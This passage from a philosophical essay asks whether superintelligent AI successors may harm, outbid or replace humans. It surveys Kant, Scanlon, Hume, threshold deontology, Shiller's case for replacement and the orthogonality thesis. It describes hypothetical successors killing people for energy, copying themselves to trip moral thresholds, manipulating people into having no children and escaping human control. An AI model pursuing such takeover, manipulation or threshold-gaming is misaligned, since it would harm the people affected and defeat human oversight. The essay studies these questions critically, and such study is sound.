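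Korsgaard also denies that some creatures matter more than others. She argues that anything good or important must be good for or important to someone, so there is no neutral standpoint from which a successor could rank itself above a human. For the same reason, she thinks that what is good for different creatures can't be added up. If the successor takes everything in the 100-unit example, it gains 200 points of welfare and ten humans die. Total welfare rises from 1,900 to 2,000, but in her view the extra 100 points are not good for anybody.

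Applied to a successor's treatment of humans, her conclusions about animals would protect more than survival. She opposes eating animals and experimenting on them. She would let people keep pets only if this was compatible with the animals' good and institutions did not leave the animals wholly at the mercy of individual humans. A successor that kept humans as companions would have to meet the same conditions.

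Refusing to add up harms can conflict with the common view that numbers matter. At Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical rate, one human's energy supply could run 120 digital minds. If all 121 beings already existed and there was only enough energy for the human or the digital minds, most people would think the numbers should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists several ways to choose between a few and many without adding up harms. One is to save the larger group to acknowledge the importance of each extra member. Another is to toss a coin, which would give the human a 50% chance. A third is to weight the coin by numbers, which would give the human a 1 in 121 chance.

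Some philosophers in Kant's tradition rely mainly on a right not to be used for others' benefit without consent, which would protect the townspeople's bodies better than their fields. This right forbids a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, because the surgeon needs the patient's body to save them. It does not forbid someone to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, because the one worker isn't needed to save the five, who would be just as safe if he had stayed at home.

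A right against being used would also stop posthumans from experimenting on us. But successors who cleared the fields would not be using the farmers, since they would get the same land and energy if the valley had always been empty. To keep the fields, the farmers would need a further right, either to the land or not to be killed. The right against use also would not entitle them to help if they could no longer afford food, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, failing to aid people is not a way of using them.

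### What could nobody reasonably reject?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find these principles, he compares objections one individual at a time. In his best-known example, Jones, a worker at a television station, is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. No single viewer has as strong an objection as Jones does, so the station must interrupt the broadcast however many people are watching.

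This seems to protect the town well unless one successor has more at stake than any human. The single successor would lose 200 points of welfare if the ten humans were spared, while each human would lose only 10 by dying. If the strength of an objection depended on the amount of welfare lost, the successor's objection would be 20 times as strong as a human's.

The humans could reply that how badly off each side would end up matters more. The successor would still have a life worth 1,800, while the humans would be dead. Scanlon allows this reply because he does not measure objections by welfare alone. The reply is good, and would be just as good if the successor had a million times as much to gain. It would not work if the successor would also die without the energy.

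Scanlon's test suits beings that can follow an argument, as most adult humans can. A baby or a cow would need a trustee to object on its behalf, and contractualists have to decide which beings should have one.

### Bargaining with nothing to offer

Thomas Hobbes and, in the twentieth century, David Gauthier based morality on mutual advantage. In their view, self-interested people accept limits on their behaviour because each expects to do better if everyone else accepts them too. Hobbes thought nobody was strong enough to ignore the rest, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces with others. A successor with copies of itself in many places would have little to fear from human plots. If humans also had nothing useful to offer, it would have little reason to include them in the agreement.

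In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume (1751) considered almost this situation when he imagined rational creatures living among us that were too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would be under no restraint of justice towards them. They would have no property of their own, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

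Hume reached this conclusion because he thought justice exists only where it is useful. If there were more than enough of everything, nobody would need rules about property. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people may take what they need to survive. The rules are useful between these extremes, but only among beings roughly equal in power. The townspeople could therefore fall outside justice because they were too weak, or because energy had become desperately scarce.

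Hume's creatures can reason, which would be enough to protect them on Kant's view but not on Hume's. Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions of justice.

Gentle usage is still a duty, and a successor that observed it would not torture humans for fun. But Hume says the weaker creatures must instantly give up whatever we covet, so the duty would not protect humans' fields. He also mentions how easily people can abuse this reasoning. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine the Indians were as powerless as these creatures, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Even if the Indians had been that powerless, taking their land would surely have been an injustice.

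Humans might get some indirect protection if one powerful successor cared about them and made their safety a condition of its dealings with the others. Pets have legal protection for much the same reason.

### When enough is at stake

Rights promise more than this, but many philosophers who believe in them think they can give way in a catastrophe. These philosophers, called threshold deontologists, think that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, but become permissible once enough is at stake. They might permit someone to torture an innocent person if that were the only way to stop a hidden nuclear device from killing a million people. Kant, by contrast, wrote that it would be better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. It is clearer to call the point at which such acts become permissible a limit, because it has nothing to do with a status threshold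 or with Nussbaum's threshold.

Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that killing an innocent person is permissible only to prevent a very large evil, such as fifty deaths. Most people who hold this kind of view think the limit depends on which right is at stake, so it takes much less to justify a punch on the nose. Cook also describes Michael Moore's comparison with a dam, where the water can rise a long way before it eventually spills over.

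Threshold deontology forbids killing an innocent person unless enough lives are at stake. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Larry Alexander's complaint that such limits are ad hoc and arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of his objections, that people might manipulate a limit. If it were fifty lives and 49 people were in danger, someone could pull a fiftieth into danger and then be permitted to kill an innocent person to save them all. Humans would rarely have the chance to do this, but a successor could do it in seconds by making one more copy of itself and putting that copy in danger.

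An even bigger problem is that a successor's gains have no obvious limit. Suppose Nagel's figure is right, and that a gain in welfare counts as much as preventing an equal loss. A human life in the 100-unit example is worth 10, so killing one person would require a benefit of at least 500, and killing ten would require at least 5,000. If the successor gains 20 per unit, it gives up only 100 by sparing the humans, so they are safe. If it gains 2,000 per unit, it gives up 10,000, which is enough to justify killing them.

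| Successor's gain per unit | Total if it takes everything | Total if it spares the humans | Cost of sparing them | Cost as a share of the attainable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 18,100 | 1,900 | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 180,100 | 19,900 | 9.95% |

The loss from sparing the humans has risen to almost four times the limit, although nothing about them has changed. A higher limit would only delay this. If the successor gains *g* per unit, the loss is 10*g* − 100, which exceeds any fixed limit once *g* is large enough. As a share of the attainable total, the loss is 0.1 − 1/*g*, which never reaches 10% because the humans use only a tenth of the energy.

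### Absolute, proportional or none?

A moral limit can be worth keeping even if its exact position is arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how fast is too fast for a road past a school, but the road should still have a speed limit. If we gave up limits and only added up welfare, a successor that gained 20 per unit could kill the ten humans to raise total welfare by about 5%.

A proportional limit looks more promising, but its protection would depend on how many people there were. If a successor were allowed to kill only if sparing people would reduce the attainable total by more than 20%, it could never kill the ten humans, however much it gained per unit. But thirty humans would need 30 units, and at 2,000 per unit, sparing them would reduce the total by nearly 30%, so the limit would allow the successor to kill them.

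The result also depends on which total we use. If the ten humans lived on an island with only 10 units of energy, a successor that gained 2,000 per unit could say that sparing them meant giving up 99.5% of what the island could produce. The loss would still be 19,900, and the same ten people would die. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose mathematical functions to determine when someone may infringe a moral constraint. A function could combine a fixed amount with a share of the total, but somebody would still have to choose the numbers and decide whether the total covers the island or the galaxy.

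An absolute limit avoids these calculations. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for building such limits into AI systems, partly so that they would not replace a hundred humans with a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. An AI that concluded mass murder would produce the most value might be right, but it is much more likely that its goals are faulty. Suppose its designers thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it would want to commit mass murder because that was what they really wanted, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that it would want to because its goals were faulty. If it then did want to, the odds would be 10,000 to 1 that its goals were faulty. This is a strong reason to give a successor a rule it will not break, though Barrington deliberately sets aside whether killing is always wrong.

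Absolute rules have trouble with risk. A ban on any act that might kill someone would forbid driving to the shops, while a ban only on acts certain to kill would allow Russian roulette. Barrington proposes rounding the expected harm. Suppose a successor rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death. A one-in-a-thousand risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths and remains forbidden. But a successor that took a million of the one-in-a-thousand risks every day would kill about a thousand people a day, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent's past risks add up.

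Even with rounding, an absolute ban would forbid killing one person to save a billion others, which few people could accept. A better solution may be to restrict what counts towards the limit. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) says that breaking a moral rule is easier to justify when it averts something horrible than when it merely makes people "quite well off". If extra happiness for the well off did not count, it would not matter whether the successor gained 20 or 2 million per unit. It would already have a splendid life with 90 units, and nothing horrible would happen to it if the humans kept the other 10.

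Humans would then be safe from a successor that only wanted a better life, but not from one in a real emergency. If a million existing minds were about to lose their power supply, even a high limit might not protect humans. To stop successors from creating such emergencies on purpose, the limit would have to exclude copies that they made knowing there was not enough energy. This is hard on the copies, but counting them would reward their makers.

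The following table compares the main views covered so far.

| View | Whom it protects | What it guarantees | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | All sentient beings | Equal weight for equal interests, but no minimum | Any larger total gain |
| Priority for the worse off | All sentient beings | Extra weight for the worse off, but no minimum | Large enough gains, or many successors who would otherwise have nothing |
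| Hierarchy view (Kagan) | All beings with moral standing, but unequally | Strong duties that he does not specify | Interests of higher beings, to an unknown extent |
| Equal status for persons (Buchanan) | Beings that can give and respond to reasons | Nobody may sacrifice them merely because others would gain more | Extreme emergencies, on most versions |
| Capabilities approach (Nussbaum) | Sentient beings that strive for things | An ample level of every central capability | Self-defence as a last resort; it does not settle conflicts between minimums |
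| Animal rights (Regan) | Subjects-of-a-life | Nobody may harm them merely to benefit others | Emergencies in which others have more to lose |
| Respect for rational beings (Kant) | Rational beings | Nobody may treat them merely as means | Nothing |
| Respect for all creatures (Korsgaard) | All sentient beings | Others must treat their good as worth pursuing | No sum of gains to others, though conflicts can be unavoidable |
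| Reasonable rejection (Scanlon) | Beings that can assess reasons, and perhaps others through trustees | Treatment under principles nobody could reasonably reject | A stronger objection from another individual |
| Mutual advantage (Hobbes, Gauthier) | Those with something to offer or threaten | Whatever the bargain provides | Loss of bargaining power |
| Humanity without justice (Hume) | Creatures too weak to resist | Gentle usage, but no property | Whatever the stronger side covets, where possessions are concerned |
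| Threshold deontology | Whoever has the right in question | The right, up to a limit | A large enough benefit or, on a stricter version, a large enough catastrophe |

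## If successors would have better lives, may they replace us?

Most protections against a successor bar it from killing people or taking what they need. But a town of 10,000 could disappear without either happening. Suppose the digital minds leave the fields alone, and the townspeople come to prefer raising digital children, who never fall ill and grow up wiser and happier than their parents. Fewer human babies are born each year, until there are none. A century later, the last human resident dies in comfort at 97, among digital grandchildren who loved her, and hardware covers the fields. If nobody was killed, robbed or deceived, did anything go wrong?

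### Replaceable animals and replaceable people

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer examined an old defence of eating meat, which treats hens as replaceable. A farmer who kills a hen painlessly ends a pleasant life, but if the farmer then raises another hen that would not otherwise have existed and whose life is just as pleasant, the world contains as much pleasure as before.

Singer pointed out that the argument can't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives are miserable. He also exempted self-conscious beings, since a person has plans and wants to go on living, and creating somebody else does not satisfy those wants. This exemption protects the townspeople who are alive today but not the next generation, who have no plans yet, so replaceability still applies to the question of which children to have.

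Suppose the ten humans in the 100-unit example live out their lives and leave their 10 units of energy behind. Those units could support ten human children with lives worth 10 each, or ten digital children with lives worth 20 each. Total utilitarians add up welfare, so they prefer the digital children, whose lives total 200 rather than 100. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Neither choice is worse for the parents, and a human child who is never conceived does not exist to lose anything. A person-affecting view therefore permits replacement here but gives no reason to prefer it.

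The two views differ more sharply on violence. If a successor killed the ten humans at the start of their lives and created ten digital minds in their place, a total utilitarian would count 100 points lost and 200 gained. On a person-affecting view, only the loss would count, because the digital minds would have been no worse off if nobody had created them.

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, notes that on the total view, if posthuman lives contained twice as much welfare as ours, a posthuman population just over half the size of ours would make the world better. Humans might then have a duty to bring about their own extinction. Utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences can resist this conclusion, since beings who do not exist have no preferences to satisfy. But the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians who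 want to maximize happiness should count the interest that possible happy people have in existing.

### The case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. It starts from the widely held belief that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by heating the planet. A person-affecting view has trouble explaining why this is wrong, because climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Many of the people born into a hotter world would never have existed in a cooler one, so they can't complain that the heat made them worse off than they would have been.

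Shiller argues that if we nevertheless have a reason not to choose the worse future, we also have a reason to choose a much better one when it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Our choices change who will live in the distant future, so we usually cannot raise or lower the welfare of particular people then. A rule against lowering future welfare can therefore only be a rule against choosing the lower level, and he sees no good reason to accept that rule without a matching one in favor of choosing the higher level. He adds that most policies with long-term effects do some harm and some good, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

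Shiller then assumes that engineers will be able to create minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can fulfil. Human bodies also need a lot of food and space. He concludes that once artificial creatures could have much better lives with the same resources, we should arrange for the human race to die out and leave the resources to them.

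He has in mind replacement without killing, in which each generation could be smaller than the last or raise artificial children instead of natural ones. He rules out forcing the change on people who do not want it, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let them keep having human children. He calls replacement the "good and decent" thing to do, but does not claim that refusing would be wrong.

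Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection give life depth, engineers could include them in successors' lives, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount. If medicine could perfect humans instead, they would still have bodies that take a lot of resources to sustain. And if the world would lose something valuable without any humans, a token number could live on in small communities. Shiller concedes a good deal with this last answer, because the argument for better lives then does not require human extinction.

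Other advocates think of successors as children. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as earlier writers who thought replacement could be desirable under certain conditions. The title of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) expresses the idea that intelligent machines would be our offspring and would carry our culture beyond the limits of our biology. Parents are usually pleased if a daughter is cleverer than they are and outlives them, so perhaps humanity should be pleased too. But parents do not normally think that a gifted child makes her brothers and sisters unnecessary. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, claims more mildly that such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die, which is a reason to have artificial children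 as well as human ones.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the four claims on which he bases his forecast:

1. The world has no consensus about how to proceed.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
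3. It will surpass present human intelligence.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

All four are predictions. Together they might show that machines will take over, but they do not show that this would be good. Sutton does offer a further reason. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks humans are not the final or ultimate beings and asks us to celebrate AI's achievements as extensions of our own civilisation. Someone could accept all of that and still want humans to continue to exist.

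Sutton also appeared in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's podcast, where researchers discuss how to define and create a "worthy successor". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports Faggella's remark that "opposable thumbs" will not remain the source of all moral value until the end of the universe. This is a good reply to people who value human anatomy for its own sake, but most defenders of humanity value the people themselves.

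Advocates know that few people agree with them. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should just be a tool for humans, Faggella told him that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

### The case for staying

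Each side suspects the other's motives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideas which belittle humanity spread because they relieve an inner conflict, since risking the loss of humans seems less dreadful if they are only cruel and irrational apes. Shiller suspects his opponents of a bias towards their own species, like biases towards one's own sex or race. Even if correct, neither diagnosis would settle whether replacement would be good.

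A more direct answer to Shiller is that people can prefer their own kind without thinking it superior. A mother would not exchange her son for a kinder and happier boy, and she does not need to prove that hers is better. Bernard Williams's defence of siding with humans gave a non-human successor no reason to spare us, but in a voluntary replacement humans make the decision, so their attachments count. They can count under Shiller's own principle too, since it tells us to benefit the future only when the sacrifice to us is comparatively small. For people who long for human grandchildren, the sacrifice may be large. Parents who choose to have a human baby also mistreat nobody, so their preference does not closely resemble racism, which involves mistreating people who exist.

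Rueda supports enhancement in some forms but rejects a programme of replacing humanity with posthumans, for three reasons:

- **The transition.** Many people would not join, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side for a long time, with new inequalities and perhaps violence.
- **Fairness between generations.** Earlier generations would pay for enhancement with money they could have spent on problems such as poverty. An asteroid or a nuclear war might then end the project before any posthuman existed.
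- **Unknown values.** Posthumans might not value what we had designed them to enjoy.

The first two are good objections to a worldwide programme, but have less force against the slow change in the town, where people pay only for the children they want. The third raises the possibility, which Rueda also mentions, that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own welfare and seek extinction to make way for something better still. Shiller's argument would seem to support this for as long as better lives remained possible without too great a sacrifice. A total utilitarian can accept an endless series of replacements, but anyone who hoped that humanity would make way for a lasting utopia should find the prospect less attractive.

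### Which successors would be worth having?

The argument that successors would have better lives applies only if their lives can go well or badly for them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, don't require this because they are planning for an emergency. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they think artificial successors could preserve part of that value.

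Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter so it can take the girl's place if she dies. Humanoid robots could likewise learn a particular person's memories, habits and affections. There would probably not be enough robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide who gets priority, perhaps the young, artists with rich inner lives, or people of outstanding moral character. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree, and propose that they entrust the choice to a machine-learning algorithm. But people would first have to decide what the algorithm should aim at, and the same disagreement would arise then.

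Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. They still think the robots could have more than instrumental value, because the robots could behave morally and might even restart life from chemicals, so that conscious beings would one day exist again.

Erler accepts that it may be wise to plan for the worst but doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we spent them writing an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A world of game-playing programs that improved forever, with no one to notice, seems similarly empty. The case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and the outcome would be better still if we could survive as them. He calls this a "benign" form of extinction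 because the species would disappear while its members lived on.

Erler also worries that the plan accepts extinction too readily, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that humanity can pursue the plan and still try to prevent extinction, just as people buy fire insurance and still try to prevent fires. They add that successors might combine electronics with human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which could bring us closer to creating beings with value of their own.

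The problem of Erler's sleepwalker also applies to the town. The last resident believed that her digital grandchildren loved her. If they felt nothing, the town had replaced its people with machines, and after her death nobody would be left to regret it. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body, but they think advanced language models could easily pass it, and that a machine with no experiences might also pass. While such doubts remain, there is a strong reason to keep some humans around, even if one accepts the rest of Shiller's argument, because people who live alongside successors can change course if they turn out to have been wrong about them.

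### Going extinct and being extinct

In the 2025 paper on whether it would be so bad if a superintelligence caused our extinction, Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state that follows. They differ much as dying differs from being dead, though people tend to conflate them. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres sorts views on what else might be bad about extinction into three groups.

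On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well, because the world would lose future happiness, knowledge or art. Parfit thought that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, because human life contains so much suffering or humans do so much damage to other species. Most oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about.

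Torres applies these views to a superintelligence that kills everyone, and to one that gives people such good arguments against having children that humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | The superintelligence kills everyone | It persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Not bad, if people choose freely |
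| Further-loss | Terrible, and the loss of the future may be the worst part | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the world is better afterwards | Very good, on most versions |

These verdicts assume that the superintelligence has no moral value. If it did, some further-loss theorists would say that humanity had not gone extinct. Torres points out that Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that others include any descendants with at least our moral status. Under these definitions, a conscious superintelligence descended from us could murder eight billion people without causing human extinction. Two people who agree that we must prevent extinction might therefore disagree about whether a superintelligence may replace us.

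Further-loss theorists also have to specify what would be lost if we went extinct. If it is happiness, happy successors could produce more of it than we do, so the same view that makes extinction seem so bad can also make replacement seem like the best outcome. If it is human friendship, singing and jokes, successors might not be able to replace them. Pro-extinctionists who want suffering to end would have no reason to welcome a successor that suffered as much as we do.

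In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres's paper claims philosophers lack a robust framework for the subject without surveying what they have written. Vilaça's own two searches for relevant work returned 259 and 174 results. He also thinks superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat that attracts attention better-supported dangers may deserve more. Finally, he complains that Torres associates a paper he wrote with Lavazza with "digital eugenics", although that paper proposed successors only for a world in which biological humans were already doomed.

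The last complaint is fair, since planning for a disaster does not mean wanting it to happen. The others are mostly about Torres's evidence and presentation, and do not undermine the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Vilaça also allows that the three families may be a useful introduction to the debate. Torres does not appear to have published a reply.

### Chosen, pressured and forced replacement

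A moral minimum for how existing individuals are treated clearly forbids a successor from replacing humans by killing, starving or sterilising them, however good the successors' lives would be. It still allows people to choose to have digital children or no children.

In an intermediate case, the successor might influence people's choice. The superintelligence in Torres's example might persuade them through sound arguments or through extraordinary skill at manipulation. Nussbaum's floor protects practical reason, so it would allow argument but rule out manipulation. But people might struggle to tell the two apart when dealing with a being that could talk them into almost anything. One safeguard would be to ensure they could hear the opposing case from someone equally persuasive.

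Successors could also displace humans by outbidding them rather than by using force. *Alignment and succession* observes that humans could gradually lose their place without anyone violating their property rights. Suppose digital minds outbid young couples for every house in a town. The sellers are glad of the money, but the couples postpone having children until it is too late. The digital minds would have respected a moral minimum that protected only life and property, but one that guaranteed a real opportunity to have a home and a family would require them to keep houses affordable for the couples.

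A free choice by most people can also close off an option for the rest. Suppose the town contains the last humans on Earth, and 9,900 of them choose digital children while 100 want human ones. Torres mentions estimates that a human population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to survive. The 100 could have children, but their line might still die out. Their neighbours have not wronged them, because nobody has to bear children to keep someone else's family line going. But the successor might owe them something. Any children they had would be entitled to good health, which inbreeding would threaten, so the successor should help prevent inbreeding, perhaps with stored eggs and sperm.

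The moral minimum would also cover the last generation of humans. Torres worries that people who knew humanity was ending might suffer a kind of despair that no ordinary catastrophe causes. In reply to a similar concern, Shiller says the last humans would have the company of one another and of their artificial children. Company would help, but it would not be enough. A successor would have to keep a hospital open for the last three residents, even if it had a better use for the building, and maintain their standard of care even though humanity was about to end.

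### Can a floor protect a species, a culture or the unborn?

The moral minimum in the previous cases is owed to individuals, and a species has no welfare of its own that could fall below it. It is also unclear what protecting humanity would involve. *'Humanity'* argues that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Shiller's small communities would preserve the biological species if that is what we value, but if we value reason or kindness, artificial successors might preserve those without any humans. People can treasure a species as they treasure an old cathedral, which is a reason to look after it but could not justify forcing anyone to have children.

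A moral minimum can do more to protect a culture, because people need others to share it with. A language is of little use to someone with nobody to talk to, and a successor that banned the town's festivals or split up its families would deprive the residents of attachments they are entitled to. This protection lasts only as long as somebody cares about the culture. Robots could learn the town's songs and keep performing them after everyone else had gone, but if the robots were unconscious, nobody would be left to care about the songs.

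Unborn humans fall into two groups. Some will exist whatever the successor does, and the moral minimum should protect them even before they are born. If a successor buries poison under a school today, it wrongs the unborn children who will fall ill from it in twenty years. Others are merely possible people, who will never exist if everyone chooses to have digital children.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count on a contractualist view. On that view, a peaceful replacement that everyone wanted would wrong nobody.

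Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. They have also argued that our obligations to the past count against extinction. *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) replies that the idea of realising the benefits of an earlier sacrifice is ambiguous. If a farmer drained the town's marshes for her descendants, it is not obvious whether digital great-grandchildren would fulfil her hopes or defeat them.

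If merely possible humans had a claim to exist, the townspeople might wrong them by having only digital children. But merely possible digital minds would presumably have the same claim, and the energy needed to support one human could support many digital minds. Giving possible beings a claim to exist would therefore probably strengthen the case for replacement. Anyone who wants the moral minimum to protect humans has good reason to limit it to beings who exist or will exist, even though it then cannot guarantee that there will always be humans.

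## Would a successor have reason to accept the minimum, and would it comply?

A moral minimum does not protect the townspeople if the successor ignores it. The successor might ignore the minimum because it has no duty to follow it, or because it has the duty and does not care. A thief who knows that stealing is wrong has a duty not to steal, but he steals anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, and motivating reasons, which someone acts on. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, gives the example of jumping into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it can't motivate someone who hasn't seen it. Similarly, the townspeople's hunger might be a reason for the successor not to clear their fields, even if it had no effect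 on what the successor did.

Whether the successor has the duty depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If the minimum is among those truths, a successor has a duty to respect it even if every successor denies this. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or person. If the successors' standards did not include the minimum, violating it would be wrong by our standards but not by theirs. The townspeople could condemn the successors but could not show that they had made a mistake.

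Constructivists think moral truths follow from the standpoint of beings who have to decide what to do, but they disagree about how much follows. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to some moral duties, so a successor would be too. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think an individual's moral duties depend on what that individual already values. On their view, a Caligula whose values were perfectly consistent might have no reason to stop being cruel, and the same could be true of a successor.

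### Must a reason connect with what the successor wants?

Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and external reasons* that people have a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have, or one they could reach from their existing motives by deliberating well. He called such reasons internal. They need not be selfish, because motives include loyalties, emotional reactions and commitments. People can also be wrong about which reasons they have. Someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in front of him, even if he thinks it is gin. Similarly, a successor that cared about humans but thought they could live without food would not realize that it had a reason to leave their fields alone.

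Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. The family's reason could explain Owen's joining only if he came to believe in it. To show that he was irrational not to believe in it, they would need reasoning that could lead him to that belief. That reasoning would have to start from motives he already has, and none of them is suitable. Williams concludes that claims like the family's are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

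Kant disagreed. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains, he thought that knowing an act is right gives someone a reason to do it, regardless of what they want. Parfit regards all reasons as external, meaning they do not depend on the agent's motives. On his view, the townspeople's hunger would give even an indifferent successor a reason to spare the fields.

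If Williams is right, humans could still sensibly call an indifferent successor cruel or selfish, but they could not truthfully call it irrational. He also leaves open whether "you ought to" means the same as "you have a reason to", so someone could accept his view and still think the successor ought to leave the town alone.

The dispute has limited bearing on the town's chances, because an external reason would not save any of its fields if the successor never acted on it. Williams adds that we have reason to encourage dispositions such as a sense of fairness in other people, partly because we have them ourselves. Anyone who designs or raises a successor has the same reason, and can act on it before the successor becomes powerful.

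### Hume, Kant and a "morality explosion"

Chalmers uses Hume and Kant to ask whether greater intelligence would itself make successors more moral. On Hume's view, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral.

If Kant is right that morality follows from rationality, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, each generation of more intelligent machines should be more moral than the last. An intelligence explosion would then bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting superintelligent beings would presumably be benign.

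Chalmers points out several gaps in this argument. A being might be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, especially if Kant's idea of rationality already includes morality. Intelligence might also affect values without improving them morally. And one can reject Kant's claims. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. He notes that people who write about AI tend to imagine minds whose goals are independent of their reasoning, though not every AI need be like this, and it is not obvious that humans are.

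Even if Kant is right, humans would lose some control. A sufficiently intelligent successor might reject the values we gave it as irrational. That would be welcome if those values were bad, but less so if they included concern for us.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom (2012) takes a position close to Hume's in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If extra energy helped it count, it could take the townspeople's power lines without hating them.

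Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, since a mind with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation and moral beliefs can move people to act by themselves. A strong enough desire could still override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent being might never acquire them. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a successor might plan superbly and be blind to moral reasons. The thesis is only about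 whether such a successor is possible, not how likely it is.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense but doubt that this kind of intelligence would let a machine escape human control. A chess program does not reflect on its goal, but it also has no information about the world beyond the board. A machine that could outwit humanity would presumably need general intelligence like ours, only more of it, and humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon see no good reason to think that a more intelligent being could not ask the same question.

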